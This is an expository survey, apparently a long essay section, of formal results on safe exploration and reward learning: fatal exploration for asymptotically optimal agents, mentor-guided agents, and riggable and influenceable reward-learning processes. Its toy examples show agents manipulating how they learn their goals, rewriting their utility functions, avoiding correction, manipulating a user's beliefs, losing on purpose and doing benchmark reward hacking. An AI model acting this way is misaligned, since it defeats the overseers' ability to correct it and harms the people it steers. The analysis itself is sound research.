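2. Now imagine a decoy world that is identical to the real one until the fourth attempt and then pays the maximum reward forever. If the real world and the plan are computable, so is the decoy.
3. The robot never completes a fourth attempt, so nothing it observes distinguishes the two worlds, and it behaves in the same way in both.
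4. In the decoy, the best available value is 1 whenever the robot is one step from completing a fourth attempt. The robot's own value stays clearly below 1, because of No Heaven. If such moments keep recurring, the gap never closes, and the robot isn't strongly optimal in the decoy world. (An induction on the length of the plan shows that they do recur.)
5. The same contradiction follows for any finite number of attempts, so the robot must lean over the rail infinitely often.
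6. If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of surviving them all is zero.

The robot can escape destruction only if the opportunity for it disappears, for instance because someone locks the robot in a room. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act. The term suggests harm, but the theorem also holds without anything bad happening, in a world where destruction was never possible. The theorem also doesn't specify when destruction will come, and the attempts can become so rare that the robot outlasts any period its owner cares about.

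In another way, the result is broader than the paper's title suggests. The argument doesn't depend on the event being the robot's own destruction, so it applies equally to knocking a passer-by off the bridge.

Weakly optimal agents face almost the same fate. For them, the recurring situation must also take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

An optimal agent can end up destroyed because both definitions compare it with the best policy from its current position. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.9 per step outdoors but walks into a cell that has no reward and no exit. No policy can get any reward in the cell, so V\* and V are both zero and there is no gap between them. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in 2011 and thought it an unavoidable consequence of learning in worlds with traps.

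A stricter standard would measure regret against a policy that acted well from the beginning, counting a loss of 0.9 for every step the agent spends in the cell. In worlds with traps, no agent can guarantee that this total grows more slowly than the number of steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no clue which is which. Asymptotic optimality is a much easier standard to meet because it does not penalize the wrong guess. Surprisingly, the theorem shows that even this standard forces an agent to take the fatal action.

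### Are the premises reasonable?

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the world is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This holds in a simulator that restarts after every crash, but not for a car on a road. Designers can sometimes make it nearly true, which Cohen and colleagues compare to parents arranging a child's surroundings so that exploring may lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck. Where mistakes are recoverable, asymptotic optimality is a useful guarantee, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that it also implies slow-growing regret, under mild conditions on discounting.

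Averages over many runs can also hide permanent losses. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the example of multiplicative rewards, where the average over many runs can differ from what a single run earns over time. Suppose each step multiplies an agent's savings by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over runs grows by 5% per step, but a typical run shrinks towards zero because one good and one bad step together leave the agent with 90% of what it had.

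The most questionable premise is that the agent must do well in every computable world. The decoys that force the robot over the rail are extremely improbable, but the guarantee must hold in each of them, however unlikely the robot thinks it is. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent can't hold back like this, but AIXI can, because it weighs each world by its probability and may decide that a test isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's restraint reasonable.

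But a bad prior can mislead an agent that relies on it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a "dogmatic" prior that gives a very high probability to zero reward forever if the agent departs from some chosen policy. Even if the danger isn't real, AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as its expected future reward from doing so stays above a small threshold, so it never discovers the mistake. We therefore can't tell from an agent's refusal to explore alone whether its caution is justified.

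No Heaven is a milder premise, since it allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, and even to earn 0.99 at every step. If the premise were false, an agent already receiving nearly perfect reward could stop exploring without violating its guarantee. In practice this exception offers little protection, because BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent keep trying everything even after reaching nearly perfect reward.

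The theorem is also consistent with the knowledge seeker's habit of putting off a trap until it has learned everything else. The theorem's main premise doesn't apply to a knowledge seeker, which has no guarantee about reward in every computable world. A knowledge seeker judges a trap by its own beliefs, which give little weight to an improbable decoy. Inq also explores for information, but it is much less cautious because it plans short expeditions without considering what comes after them. If a sealed room reveals 2 bits at once and each of three buttons outside reveals 1, Inq presses the buttons first on a four-step expedition but goes straight through the door on a one-step expedition.

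### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own response is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it isn't exploiting what it knows, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon, and learns from what follows. It begins with a prior over worlds and another over the mentor's possible policies. At each step it defers with probability

Σ over m, Σ over k < m of [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] × min [ 1, (η / m) × G(m, k) ].

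This closely resembles Inq's total probability of exploring, but G(m, k) is now the information Mentee expects to gain about the world and the mentor from m steps under the mentor's control.

If Mentee has a bounded horizon and its priors have finite entropy and include the truth, its probability of deferring to the mentor provably goes to zero, for the same reason that Inq's probability of exploring does. Under the same conditions, Mentee's value is also provably at least as high as the mentor's in the long run. It can be higher because Mentee plans with what it has learned instead of imitating the mentor.

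They tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 maze with dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while a trap gave −30 at every step forever, so one step in a trap cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Since only Mentee had access to someone who knew the traps, the test is stronger evidence for the value of such a mentor than for Mentee's rule for consulting one. But because Mentee outperformed the mentor, the test also shows that the mentor needn't be good at the task.

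Even with this guarantee, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting, if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Plaut and colleagues identify a further weakness in results of this kind, which compare the agent with a mentor placed in the agent's current position. An agent in a trap therefore matches the mentor, who would be equally helpless there, just as the trapped agent discussed earlier counted as optimal.

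### Recent work on irreversible errors

Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent from the same state and let each follow its own path. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent hell, the agent's regret grows with every step. The researchers assume that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Before taking an action, their agent measures how far its current situation is from those where the mentor has already shown it that action, and asks for help if the distance is above a threshold.

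Setting the threshold well keeps the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe small, and the total goes to zero as the planned run gets longer. One catastrophe can cost at most the reward of the whole run, T steps, so the regret is at most about T times that risk. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both therefore become negligible per step, and according to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for worlds with traps and infinitely many states. But progress is slow. Ignoring constant factors, in a run of a million steps the agent would ask about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build.

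*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining gives zero reward and teaches the agent nothing. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation, and that the reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less like that one.

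They show that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also show that caution can't always succeed. If every situation lies at a distance of T, acting even once might lose about T in reward, while always abstaining might forgo T, and the agent has no safe way to find out which. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region, and only where its evidence doesn't show that acting is harmful. When situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, its regret per step goes to zero.

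This agent needs no mentor and no list of dangers, and its assumption of gradual change rules out decoys in which a disastrous action becomes very good in a nearly identical situation. But its bounds, like those of Plaut and colleagues, get worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows. It also needs to be able to do nothing safely, which a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't do.

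## What a reward-learning process is and how to value it

The agents discussed so far either had no task reward or could recognise it when they received it. But designers often can't write down the reward they want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual cycle. The designer starts with a simple stand-in for the real goal, the agent finds an easy way to score well on it without doing what the designer intended, and the designer adds another requirement and tries again.

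Language-model agents that run code and edit files have the same problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests how often they earn a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites a finding that agents can sometimes get near-perfect scores on major benchmarks by hacking alone.

One response is to have the agent learn the reward function from people, who can correct the function when they see the agent exploiting a mistake in it. But if the agent keeps learning while it acts, its actions can affect what it learns.

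### Value learners

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gave an early formal account of such agents. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise reward, whatever people meant the reward to stand for, so Dewey expected very intelligent ones to pursue goals that conflict with ours. He proposed value learners, which start out unsure which utility function is right. The designer supplies a set of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability based on the agent's history. To choose an action, the agent scores every history that might follow by each candidate, and weights each score by the probability that the candidate would have after that history.

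The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains why the weights must come from the later estimate. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can check which before it delivers. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. By the drone's present estimate, a delivery to either place is worth 0.5 whether or not it checks, so checking only lowers its expected score by 0.1. By the estimate it will have after checking, it can make a delivery worth 1, so checking raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.9.

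### Probabilities over reward functions

Armstrong and colleagues define a reward-learning process as a rule that takes a complete history h, from the agent's first action to its last observation, and assigns a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R. They point out that anything people would informally call reward learning must at least produce such probabilities.

The definition also covers processes that few people would call learning. Suppose an agent has to look up its task on a list. If it can only read the list, it learns something that was true all along. If it can also write on the list, it can enter an easy task and then read it back. The rule that the right task is whatever is on the list at the end still gives a probability to every candidate after every history, so it meets the definition. The change from a read-only list to a writable one is easy to miss, and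 a more capable agent may be able to edit a list that a weak agent can only read. Asking a person raises the same difficulty, because the way the agent asks may change the answer.

### The cooking-and-washing robot

A designer who has such a process must still decide how the agent should value its plans. Stuart Armstrong's essays *Reward function learning* (2018) explore this choice using the example of a household robot that may have been bought to cook or to wash.

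The robot starts in a central square. Two uncooked pizzas are one square north, and a patch of mud is one square south. A lever one square west sets the robot's reward to washing, and another lever two squares east sets it to cooking. The robot cooks, washes or moves a lever by entering the corresponding square. If it walks into a wall, it switches off and the run ends.

The cooking reward gives 0.5 for each pizza, and the washing reward gives 0.5 for the mud. Both subtract 0.05 for every turn that ends with the robot still on. The robot gives each reward a probability of one half until it reaches a lever. After that, it is certain of the reward set by the lever it visited most recently.

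Let h be a complete history of m steps, hᵢ its first i steps, and R(hᵢ) the reward that R gives for step i. If the robot has taken n steps so far, it could score h in four ways:

- **Final scoring** judges the whole history by the estimate at the end: Σ over R of P(R | h) × [R(h₁) + … + R(hₘ)].
- **Future-only scoring** also uses the estimate at the end but leaves out past steps: Σ over R of P(R | h) × [R(hₙ₊₁) + … + R(hₘ)].
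- **Present scoring** judges the whole history by the estimate now: Σ over R of P(R | hₙ) × [R(h₁) + … + R(hₘ)].
- **Running scoring** judges each step by the estimate at that step: Σ over R of [P(R | h₁)R(h₁) + … + P(R | hₘ)R(hₘ)].

The value of a policy is its average score over the complete histories it could lead to. Dewey's value learner uses final scoring.

### Plans that the robot abandons

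Under final scoring, the best plan is for the robot to cook the pizzas, return to the centre, walk east to the cooking lever and switch off. It ends up certain that cooking was right, so it scores 1 for the pizzas minus 0.2 for four turns, for a total of 0.8. Visiting the lever before cooking takes one more turn and scores 0.75. Doing both chores without touching a lever scores 0.6, because the robot's estimate stays at half and half.

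With future-only scoring, the robot starts out with the same plan. Once it has cooked, however, walking to the cooking lever would only use up turns, because the pizzas it has already made no longer count. Back in the centre, it finds two better plans, each worth 0.35 from then on. It can wash the mud and then set the lever to washing, or set the lever first and then wash.

If the robot washes first, its estimate changes again. The washing is now in the past too, so the robot switches off without visiting a lever, and the whole run scores 0.6 by the final estimate. If it sets the lever first, it still washes afterwards. Under the final estimate, washing was right all along, the pizzas count for nothing, and the run scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

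An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan and later prefers a different one, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Economists know the problem from discounting, and it can lead to extremely bad behaviour, according to *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). Suppose an agent divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. It prefers a reward of 15 in eleven days to a reward of 10 in ten days, because 15/12 is more than 10/11. Ten days later it prefers the 10 immediately, because the 15 is still a day away and worth only 7.5.

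The robot doesn't discount, but it is still inconsistent because its past reward can change. The lever it visits last determines whether the pizzas were worth 1 or nothing, so leaving out past reward can change which plan is best. This can't happen with an ordinary reward function, because past reward is then a fixed amount.

In 1955 Robert Strotz proposed a remedy called consistent planning. As *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes it, the agent takes its future selves' behaviour into account and looks for a plan that none of them will want to abandon. A robot that plans this way washes the mud first, so that its later self won't be tempted to switch to washing. It then sets the lever to cooking, cooks and switches off. This takes seven turns and scores 0.65, which is 0.15 less than the robot could score if it could rely on its later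 self.

### Judging by the present estimate

With the levers where they are, a robot using present scoring does both chores without encountering a lever, so the problem doesn't show. It appears if the cooking lever is moved to the room with the pizzas and the washing lever to the room with the mud. The robot still plans to cook and then wash, for an expected score of 0.6. But when it enters the pizza room, it becomes certain that cooking is right, so it switches off without washing. This run scores 0.95 by its new estimate but only 0.45 by its first, which favored doing both chores.

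Present scoring can also make an agent refuse to learn. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows this with an example called "Cake or Death". An agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which utility function is correct before it acts.

By the agent's present estimate, three deaths are worth 1.5 and one cake is worth 0.5. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5. If it asks, it will either hear "cake" and bake one or hear "death" and cause three, for an average of 1, so it prefers not to ask. Under final scoring, the cake would be worth 1 and the deaths 3, for an average of 2, so the agent would ask.

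### Judging each step by the estimate at the time

With running scoring and the levers back in their original places, the robot goes to the cooking lever, cooks, goes to the washing lever, and washes. It loses 0.45 over nine turns, so it scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 1.05. It never abandons this plan, because later events can't change the score of an earlier step. But it no longer learns anything about its task from the levers, and uses them to set its reward to whatever it can most easily earn next.

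An agent with access to its own code could go further and rewrite its utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a command that does this. If the agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, its best choice is to switch to one that gives every outcome the maximum value, after which it has no reason to play well.

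### Why keep final scoring?

Armstrong keeps final scoring because it is consistent and because it measures reward by the reward function that the agent ends up with. Each complete history has one fixed score,

R\*(h) = Σ over R of P(R | h) × [total reward of h according to R],

and the agent tries to maximise the average of that same score at every step. He rejects running scoring, which is also consistent, because an agent that flips its reward back and forth isn't what anyone means by a reward learner. That is a reasonable judgement, but it also counts against final scoring. A robot that cooks first and then walks to a lever to make cooking the right task isn't learning what its task is either.

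*Reward function learning* acknowledges such flaws. The walk to the lever earns no reward and serves only to justify what the robot has already done. If the robot switched off right after cooking, it would score 0.95 by the cooking reward and −0.05 by the washing reward. The plan it prefers scores 0.8 and −0.2, which is worse by both rewards. It rejects the better plan because, without a visit to the lever, the estimate stays evenly split between the two rewards and the final score is only 0.45.

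Final scoring is also awkward to learn from. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimates after each step, using the reward for that step. Cooking appears to be worth 0.45 when the robot does it, but turns out to be worth 0.95 once the robot has reached the lever. An algorithm that waits for the total at the end of the run avoids this error.

An agent that can't plan to the end of the run may instead always look N steps ahead. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that such an agent will want its next self to look only N − 1 steps ahead, so that both care about the same stretch of the future. This approximation can therefore bring back the inconsistency that final scoring avoids.

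### The case for present scoring

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defends a form of present scoring, which it traces to Schmidhuber. In the paper's example, an agent should move diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

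An agent with running scoring uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. An agent with present scoring has no reason to use the tiles, because it judges its plans by its current reward function. If it foresees that its goal will change, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present goal will last, it has no reason to avoid the user, and in this example it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

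Time inconsistency can therefore be useful, because an agent that doesn't anticipate a correction won't resist it. But it also won't seek corrections, which is a serious drawback if people expect it to find out what they want. Making the agent more farsighted doesn't help. Everitt, Filan and colleagues warn that a farsighted value learner with present scoring will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. The robot with levers in its work rooms has this motive, since disconnecting the levers would let it do both chores and score 0.6 instead of 0.45.

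Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find similar trade-offs when the reward comes from a person whose preferences change. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100 per step, but it turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. If the AI scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, influencing him is worthwhile from the third step. If it scores every step by his final preferences, influencing him is worthwhile after a single step. Scoring by his initial preferences protects him here, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one.

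They compare eight objectives, including these three, and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They liken standard training from human feedback to scoring by final preferences, because people judge a response after the model has had a chance to persuade them. The comparison with reward learning isn't exact, because Bob's preferences really change and there may be no fact about which ones should count, whereas the robot's owner may have had a definite task in mind from the start.

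### When past reward stops mattering

Final and future-only scoring give different results for the robot because it can still change what its past steps were worth. Suppose instead that there are no levers and the robot's owner is waiting in the right-hand square. The owner has already decided on cooking or washing, with equal probability, and will tell the robot if it comes to ask. The table gives the average score for each plan the robot might follow after cooking. The lever plans are available only in the original version, and asking only in the new one.

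| After cooking, the robot… | Final scoring | Future-only scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| switches off | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| washes and switches off | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| sets the lever to cooking | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.95 |
| sets the lever to washing, then washes | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| asks the owner, then washes only if told to | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.45 |

The two methods rank the plans differently with levers because the value of the cooking step depends on what the robot does next. With the owner, that value averages 0.45 whatever the robot does, so the rankings agree. Both methods favour washing without asking, because the walk takes away more value than the answer adds.

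*Reward function learning* proves a general version of this result, which holds when the agent's present estimate equals the average of its possible final estimates, whatever the agent does from then on. Armstrong calls such a process unriggable. Final and future-only scoring then differ by an amount that the agent can no longer affect, so the agent can ignore past reward and use Q-learning.

Running scoring also agrees with them on average, though not in every run. If the robot cooks and then asks, running scoring always gives the cooking step 0.45, while final scoring gives it 0.95 or −0.05, depending on the answer.

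Present scoring can still lead to different choices. The "Cake or Death" agent cannot influence the answer, which is equally likely to be "cake" or "death". But it refuses to ask because it gives no credit for acting on what it would learn.

The robot's levers violate the condition because the robot can choose its final estimate by choosing where to walk. Armstrong expects learning from human feedback to generally violate it too, because the agent's actions affect the feedback people give.

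## How an agent can steer what it learns to want

An agent that can affect its final estimate of the reward can raise its score either by doing well on the reward function it ends up with or by making sure that function is easy to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues worked out which reward-learning processes allow the second strategy, and what an agent will give up to pursue it.

### Two conditions on learning

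*Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay that introduces their paper, begins with a coin tossed and left on a rock. Suppose the side facing up determines the agent's task. The agent starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2. If it looks, that estimate becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average final estimate is still 1/2, and looking changes only the remaining variance, from 1/4 to 0. But an agent that can pick up the coin can set it to heads, which guarantees that its final estimate is 1.

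The first condition says that the agent can't move the average. To state it exactly, note that reward functions can be averaged like numbers. An even mixture of two functions gives each history the average of the two rewards. The expected reward function after a complete history h is

R̄(h) = Σ over R of P(R | h) × R.

A reward-learning process is unriggable if, for every history g that the agent might have so far, the sum

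Σ over h of P(h | g, π) × R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π, where h runs over the complete histories that begin with g. Otherwise the process is riggable. The coin process is unriggable for an agent that can only look, and riggable for one that can turn the coin over.

The second condition says that the agent is learning a fact about the world. A process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule η, which gives each candidate reward function a probability in each world w, such that for every complete history

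P(R | h) = Σ over w of η(R | w) × P(w | h).

The history then matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because under Bayes' rule the agent's future beliefs about the world average out to its present ones, P(w | g), whatever it does. The average final probability of R is therefore Σ over w of η(R | w) × P(w | g), which doesn't depend on the policy.

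### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, once, and treats the answer as final. B is the reward function for bankers and D is the one for doctors. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so B gives 10 and D gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. The model leaves out the career itself, and the two numbers stand for the reward the child can expect from it later.

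There are four possible worlds, each named by the mother's answer and then the father's, so in BD the mother says banker and the father says doctor. The child always learns by the same rule, but the rule's properties depend on the prior over these worlds.

Suppose first that the parents are known to agree, so BB and DD each have probability 1/2. Let η assign B to world BB and D to world DD. If either parent says "banker", only BB remains possible, so the formula and the child's rule both make B certain. The same holds for "doctor" and D, so the process is uninfluenceable.

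If the parents' answers are independent and all four worlds are equally likely, each parent says "banker" with probability 1/2. The expected reward function is ½B + ½D whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because no η can produce it. If the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain, equally likely, and the child becomes certain of B. The average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both are 1, so η would have to assign B to world BD. If the father says "doctor", BD and DD remain, and by the same argument η would have to assign D to BD. It can't do both, so the right career in BD depends on which parent the child asks.

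Finally, suppose the child knows that the world is BD. Asking the mother leads to B and asking the father leads to D, so the expected reward function depends on the action, which makes the process riggable. The child learns nothing from either answer and chooses its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

A single calculation covers all these cases. The mother says "banker" with probability P(BB) + P(BD), and the father with probability P(BB) + P(DB). The process is unriggable if P(BD) = P(DB), and uninfluenceable only if both are zero. Because B is worth 9 more than D, asking the mother is worth

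9 × [ P(BD) − P(DB) ]

more than asking the father. The table adds a case in which the child is unsure of both answers but thinks the mother more likely to say "banker".

| The child's beliefs | Score if it asks the mother | Score if it asks the father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
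| The world is BD | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| BB 0.4, BD 0.3, DB 0.1, DD 0.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | Riggable |

### Worse by every reward function

So far, the child has been able to steer without any penalty. Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, perhaps because she lives further away. The child still knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

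| The child asks | It learns | Reward by B | Reward by D | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mother | B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| the father | D | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would have scored higher under both functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function, so the child loses 1 either way to get an answer it already knew.

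Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, from some point in the history onwards,

R(h) > R(h′)

for every candidate R, every complete history h that the better policy might produce, and every h′ that the worse policy might produce. By each candidate, the worst result of the better policy therefore beats the best result of the worse one. The cooking robot met this definition when it walked to a lever to justify the pizzas it had already made.

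The child may make such a sacrifice even when it is unsure of the answers. With the beliefs in the last row of the earlier table, asking the mother is worth 7.3 − 1 = 6.3, which is still more than 5.5. She might say "doctor", and whatever she says, the child ends up 1 worse off by both functions. The loss can be much larger. A child that knows the world is BD will accept any penalty below 9. If the penalty is 8.9, it ends up with 1.1 by the banker function and −7.9 by the doctor function, when it could have had 10 and 1.

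Rohin Shah gives a more familiar example in the Alignment Newsletter. Sandra, a student, expects her teacher to say that a project is due this week, so she asks whether it is due next week or the week after. The teacher answers "next week". Suppose Sandra's best plan for any fixed deadline would be to start work today. If she instead spends today getting the deadline moved, she does worse than if she had started work, whichever possible deadline we judge her by.

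Shah also shows how an ordinary-looking learning rule can cause the problem. A robot infers that Alice likes apples if she eats an apple, and bananas if she eats a banana. Apples are firmer and easier for the robot to grasp, so it would score better if Alice liked apples. So it throws the bananas away, Alice eats an apple, and the robot concludes that she likes apples. It would do this whichever fruit she preferred. In 2020, Shah thought that most existing reward-learning systems could behave like this, given a powerful enough optimiser.

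### Which processes lead to a sacrifice

If the learning process is unriggable, the agent has no motive to choose a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every candidate reward function. For each candidate R, let c(R) be a number between the worse policy's best result and the better policy's worst result. Average c(R) over the candidates, weighting each by its expected final probability. The agent can't change these probabilities, so the average is the same for both policies. The better policy scores above this average and the worse policy scores below it, so an agent that maximises its score won't choose the worse one.

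A riggable process doesn't always lead the agent to sacrifice reward. When asking the mother carries no penalty, the child loses no reward under either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its rewards makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so an even mixture of two old functions becomes an even mixture of their replacements. The evidence that leads to each label stays the same.

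In the child example, the proof replaces B with a function that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and D with one that gives −1 for the mother and 0 for the father. Both new functions give exactly 1 more for asking the father. But the child asks the mother, because asking her leads to the first function and scores 1, while asking the father leads to the second and scores 0. In a longer run, the proof makes the same replacement at the last point where the agent's action can still change the expected reward function.

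A designer who sees no sacrifice with the current rewards therefore can't conclude that the process is safe with others.

As stated, though, the theorem has an exception. Its definition of unriggable fixes the expected reward function, whereas the argument above needs the expected probability of each candidate to be fixed. These can come apart when there are four or more candidates. Suppose an agent goes left or right and then sees a fair coin, and the combination determines which of four reward functions it learns:

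| Outcome | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | R₄ | Function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, heads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | R₃ |
| Left, tails | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | R₄ |
| Right, heads | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | R₁ |
| Right, tails | −3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | R₂ |

Going left always scores 0 and going right always scores 1, so the agent goes right. But going right is certain to be worse than going left by all four functions. The process still counts as unriggable, because the average of R₁ and R₂ is the same function as the average of R₃ and R₄.

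The stricter condition in *Reward function learning* removes the exception by requiring the average final probability of each candidate to stay fixed. Uninfluenceable processes always meet it. With only two candidates, as in the child's case, the two conditions are equivalent.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Even with two candidates, an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. On heads, the agent plays white and its reward is 1 if white wins; on tails, it plays black and its reward is 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to invert the reward, so that it plays the same side as before but receives the reward for the other side winning.

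The process is unriggable because the agent gets the white reward with probability one half, with or without the inversion. Without the inversion, it gets that reward if the coin lands heads, and with the inversion, it gets that reward if the coin lands tails.

But losing a game of chess deliberately is much easier than winning one. Suppose that, ignoring draws, the agent would win half its games against this opponent. It would score 0.5 on average by playing to win, but 1 by inverting the reward and losing on purpose, so it inverts the reward and loses every game. It hasn't sacrificed reward with certainty, because losing scores well under the inverted function, though badly under the original.

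The agent can't change how often it gets each reward, but it can change which reward goes with which world. Shah illustrates the same weakness with deadlines. Suppose half of all projects are easy and take one week, and half are hard and take two. Half the deadlines are one week away, and half are two weeks away. If deadlines are unrelated to difficulty, a quarter of the projects are hard ones due in a week. A student who could arrange early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects would never miss a deadline, yet half the deadlines would still be early. This manipulation is unriggable only if she commits to it before learning whether her project is easy or hard. Once she knows it is hard, she can push the expected deadline later.

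In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compares an unriggable process to a treatment whose average effect is zero, and an uninfluenceable one to a treatment that has no effect on any individual. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, even though it affects every patient.

### An uninfluenceable twin

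Another theorem by Armstrong and colleagues seems to make this distinction unimportant. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a different set of worlds. The counterpart gives the same forecasts of what the agent will observe and the same expected reward function after every history. The new set can always be the set of all deterministic worlds, each of which fixes what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions.

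For the child with independent parents, the original four worlds are enough. The construction starts with the average function, ½B + ½D. For each parent, it adds ½(B − D) in worlds where that parent would say "banker" and subtracts it in worlds where that parent would say "doctor".

| World | Reward function in that world | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 B − 1/2 D | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 1/2 B + 1/2 D | 5.5 |
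| DD | 3/2 D − 1/2 B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their functions is

½ (3/2 B − 1/2 D) + ½ (1/2 B + 1/2 D) = B,

which matches the original rule. In numbers, 14.5 and 5.5 average to 10. If the father says "doctor", the average over BD and DD is D, and 5.5 and −3.5 average to 1. The other two answers work the same way. The choice of functions isn't unique. Assigning 2B to BB, 2D to DD and zero to the other two worlds gives the same averages.

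This equivalence provides little protection, because it doesn't change what the agent does. The two processes have the same expected reward function after every history, so any given policy gets the same score under both, and the same policy is best. If an unriggable process leads to bad behaviour, the equivalent uninfluenceable process does too.

Applying the construction to the chess game makes this plain. Let W be the white reward, so the black reward is 1 − W. The twin needs worlds in which the coin's result can depend on whether the agent inverts the reward:

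| Coin if the agent does nothing | Coin if it inverts the reward | Reward function in that world |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/2 |
| Heads | Tails | 2W − 1/2 |
| Tails | Heads | 3/2 − 2W |
| Tails | Tails | 1/2 |

The four worlds are equally likely. If the agent does nothing and sees heads, the first two remain, and their functions average to W, as they should. But a real coin falls the same way whatever the agent chooses, so only the first and last worlds are possible. In both, the reward is 1/2 however the game goes. The agent prefers one move to another only because of the other two worlds, which can't exist. It loses on purpose even though it is formally learning a fact about the world.

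Armstrong and colleagues give a similar case with the parents. Both parents write down their answers, then the child chooses one parent and sees both answers. The child can now tell BD from the other three worlds, so the original construction fails. The twin needs sixteen worlds, and in twelve of them the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Those twelve worlds are impossible, but each is offset by others, so the child's forecasts are still correct.

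The rewards are also strange. No one proposed 3/2 B − 1/2 D as a career goal, and it penalises whatever the doctor function, D, rewards. The theorem shows that some set of facts could be treated as what the agent is learning, but not that anyone cares about them.

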